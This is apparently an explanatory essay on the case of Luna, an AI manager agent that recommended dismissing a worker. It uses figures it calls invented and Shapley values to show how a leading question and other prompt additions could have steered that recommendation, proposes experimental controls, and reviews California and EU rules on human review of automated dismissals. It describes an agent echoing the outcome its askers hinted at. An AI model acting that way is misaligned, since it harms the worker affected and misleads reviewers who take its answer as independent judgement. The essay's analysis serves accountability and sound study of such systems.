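The table shows how often the agent recommends dismissal under each of the eight combinations. All the figures are invented.

| Additions | Dismissal recommended |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| R | 5% |
| F | 10% |
| Q | 15% |
| R and F | 45% |
| R and Q | 30% |
| F and Q | 40% |
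| R, F and Q | 90% |

The additions strengthen one another, so they can't be compared by testing each one alone or by removing one at a time from the full set. News of a warning, for example, matters more to an agent that has just read that dismissal requires one. The rates for the three additions alone add up to only 30%, far short of the 90% they produce together. When one is removed from the full set, the rate falls by 50 points without the reminder, 60 without the fact and 45 without the question. Those falls add up to 155 points, more than the whole effect.

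Shapley values deal with this problem. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here, the Shapley value of each addition is the average number of points it contributes across all six orders in which the three could be added.

| Order of arrival | Points from R | Points from F | Points from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, F, Q | 5 | 40 | 45 |
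| R, Q, F | 5 | 60 | 25 |
| F, R, Q | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| F, Q, R | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Q, R, F | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Q, F, R | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Average | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.2 |

In the first row, for example, the reminder raises the rate from 0% to 5%, the fact then raises it to 45%, and the question raises it to 90%. Apart from rounding, the three averages add up to the full 90-point increase. The fact has the largest share, but the question's share is nearly as large, so an employer with these results couldn't dismiss the question as a formality.

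The reminder contributes 5 points when it comes first and 50 when it comes last, a difference the average doesn't show. The first row is closest to the San Francisco exchange, in which the request to find the handbook came first. In a similar exchange where the news and the question then arrived in one message, an observer could see only their joint effect of 85 points.

One comparison is more useful than the shares for deciding whether the recommendation expresses the agent's own judgement. Given the policy and the warning, the agent recommends dismissal 45% of the time without the leading question and 90% of the time with it. Half of the recommendations in the full condition therefore depend on a question that added no rule or fact.

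### Two controls

The question may have raised the rate because it was leading or simply because it called for a decision. Researchers could separate these effects by adding a question that leads the other way, such as "Doesn't she deserve another chance?", to the policy and the fact.

If the agent still recommended dismissal 80% of the time, the direction of the question would account for only 10 points. Most of the rise from 45% would come from asking the agent to decide, and the recommendation would largely reflect the agent's own reading of the record. If the rate fell to 5%, the direction would account for 85 points, and the critics would be right that the asker had chosen the outcome. The Shapley values would be the same in both cases because they are calculated from only the original eight combinations.

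The second control is to send the same text to other models. Suppose another model recommends dismissal in 20% of runs when it receives all three additions. The first model's rate is 90%, so the 70-point difference comes from the models. The three shares could not have shown this difference, because they divide only the effect of changing the prompts, and the same model produced all eight results. Similarly, a farmer who varies the water and fertiliser on plots of the same wheat can divide the extra yield between them, but can't learn how much of the harvest is due to the wheat.

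Researchers could assign the model a share by treating a change of model as a fourth addition, but that share would depend on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose the other model recommends dismissal 20% of the time with all three additions and never otherwise. Moving from that model with no additions to the first model with all three still raises the rate by 90 points. The change of model contributes 29.6 of those points, averaged over the 24 possible orders of the four changes. If the two models behaved identically, the change would contribute nothing, even though a model would still have read the record and written every recommendation.

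If most models would have done the same, as Andon Labs claims, Luna's recommendation didn't depend on anything peculiar to Claude Opus 4.8. But the model may still have contributed to the recommendation, and the prompts may still have left it a choice.

An experiment like this would need many more runs than the three per model in Andon Labs' replays. With 100 runs in each condition, a true rate of 45% would usually produce an observed rate between about 35% and 55%, so researchers could clearly distinguish it from 90% but not from 40%. They would also have to vary the worker's record, since the question might have little effect when the case for dismissal is overwhelming.

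### Who must answer for a dismissal

Who must answer for the dismissal doesn't depend on how much each factor contributed to it. In the theft example, the false statement explains nearly everything the agent did, but a person or a company must still answer for the agent's actions. The worker can't bring a claim against the agent, because it has no legal standing to sign a contract, pay damages or appear in court.

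In San Francisco, the workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, although News Anyway reports that the shop belongs to a subsidiary called Vendings and Stuff. The Next Web argues that the harder case will come when nobody stands behind the agent. An ordinary employer could pay less attention than Andon Labs did, but it would still be the employer if it let an agent send dismissal letters that nobody read, and not reading them would hardly be a defence.

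California law generally lets employers dismiss workers without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't unlawful, such as discrimination. A worker dismissed for lateness therefore has little legal basis to argue that the dismissal was premature. In September 2026, after Luna's case, California adopted a law against dismissal by AI alone. It probably would not have covered that case, because people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out.

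Much depends on what counts as "alone". An earlier California bill, SB 7, tried to address employers that add a person to the process only for show. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The bill would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they relied primarily on one, it would have required a human reviewer to check the output and consider other relevant information. Andon Labs says it knew about formal talks with the worker that Luna didn't know about, so its reviewers had at least some information of their own.

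The European Union has had a broader rule since 2018. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to fire someone clearly qualifies. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

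An employer can't avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve". European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that human oversight must be meaningful and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, a shift supervisor who must accept whatever the agent recommends doesn't count as a human decision maker.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it an automatically calculated score of how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise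 lose their protection, because the bank could claim the decision as its own and the agency, which knew how the score worked, could deny having made one.

The same reasoning could apply to a manager agent. If reviewers approve nearly everything it recommends, a court might treat the recommendation itself as the decision. But SCHUFA was a separate company selling a score, so a court would have to extend the judgment to cover an employer's own agent. The GDPR would cover the staff of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where Mona is the manager, but not normally a worker in San Francisco. Swedish employment law separately requires an employer to have objective grounds for a dismissal.

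An employer could test how heavily reviewers rely on an agent by putting a deliberate error in a few recommendations, such as counting an approved absence as a late arrival, and seeing whether the reviewers notice before anything reaches a worker. This is a better check than counting how often reviewers depart from the agent's recommendations, though the count could be a first step. A reviewer who approves 49 out of 50 may still be thinking independently if 49 of them were sound.

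Rules about human review mainly guard against people who defer too readily to a machine. Luna's case shows a different weakness in these rules, because the agent may have given the answer that people had hinted at. If the same people then review that answer, they can mistake their own opinion for independent support. They might then become more confident in dismissing the worker than they would have been without the agent.

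A reviewer could reduce this risk by writing down a provisional decision and reasons before reading the agent's recommendation. If the company kept every message the agent received, the worker could see whether someone had steered it. She would also need a chance to explain the late arrivals to a person who could still change the outcome.
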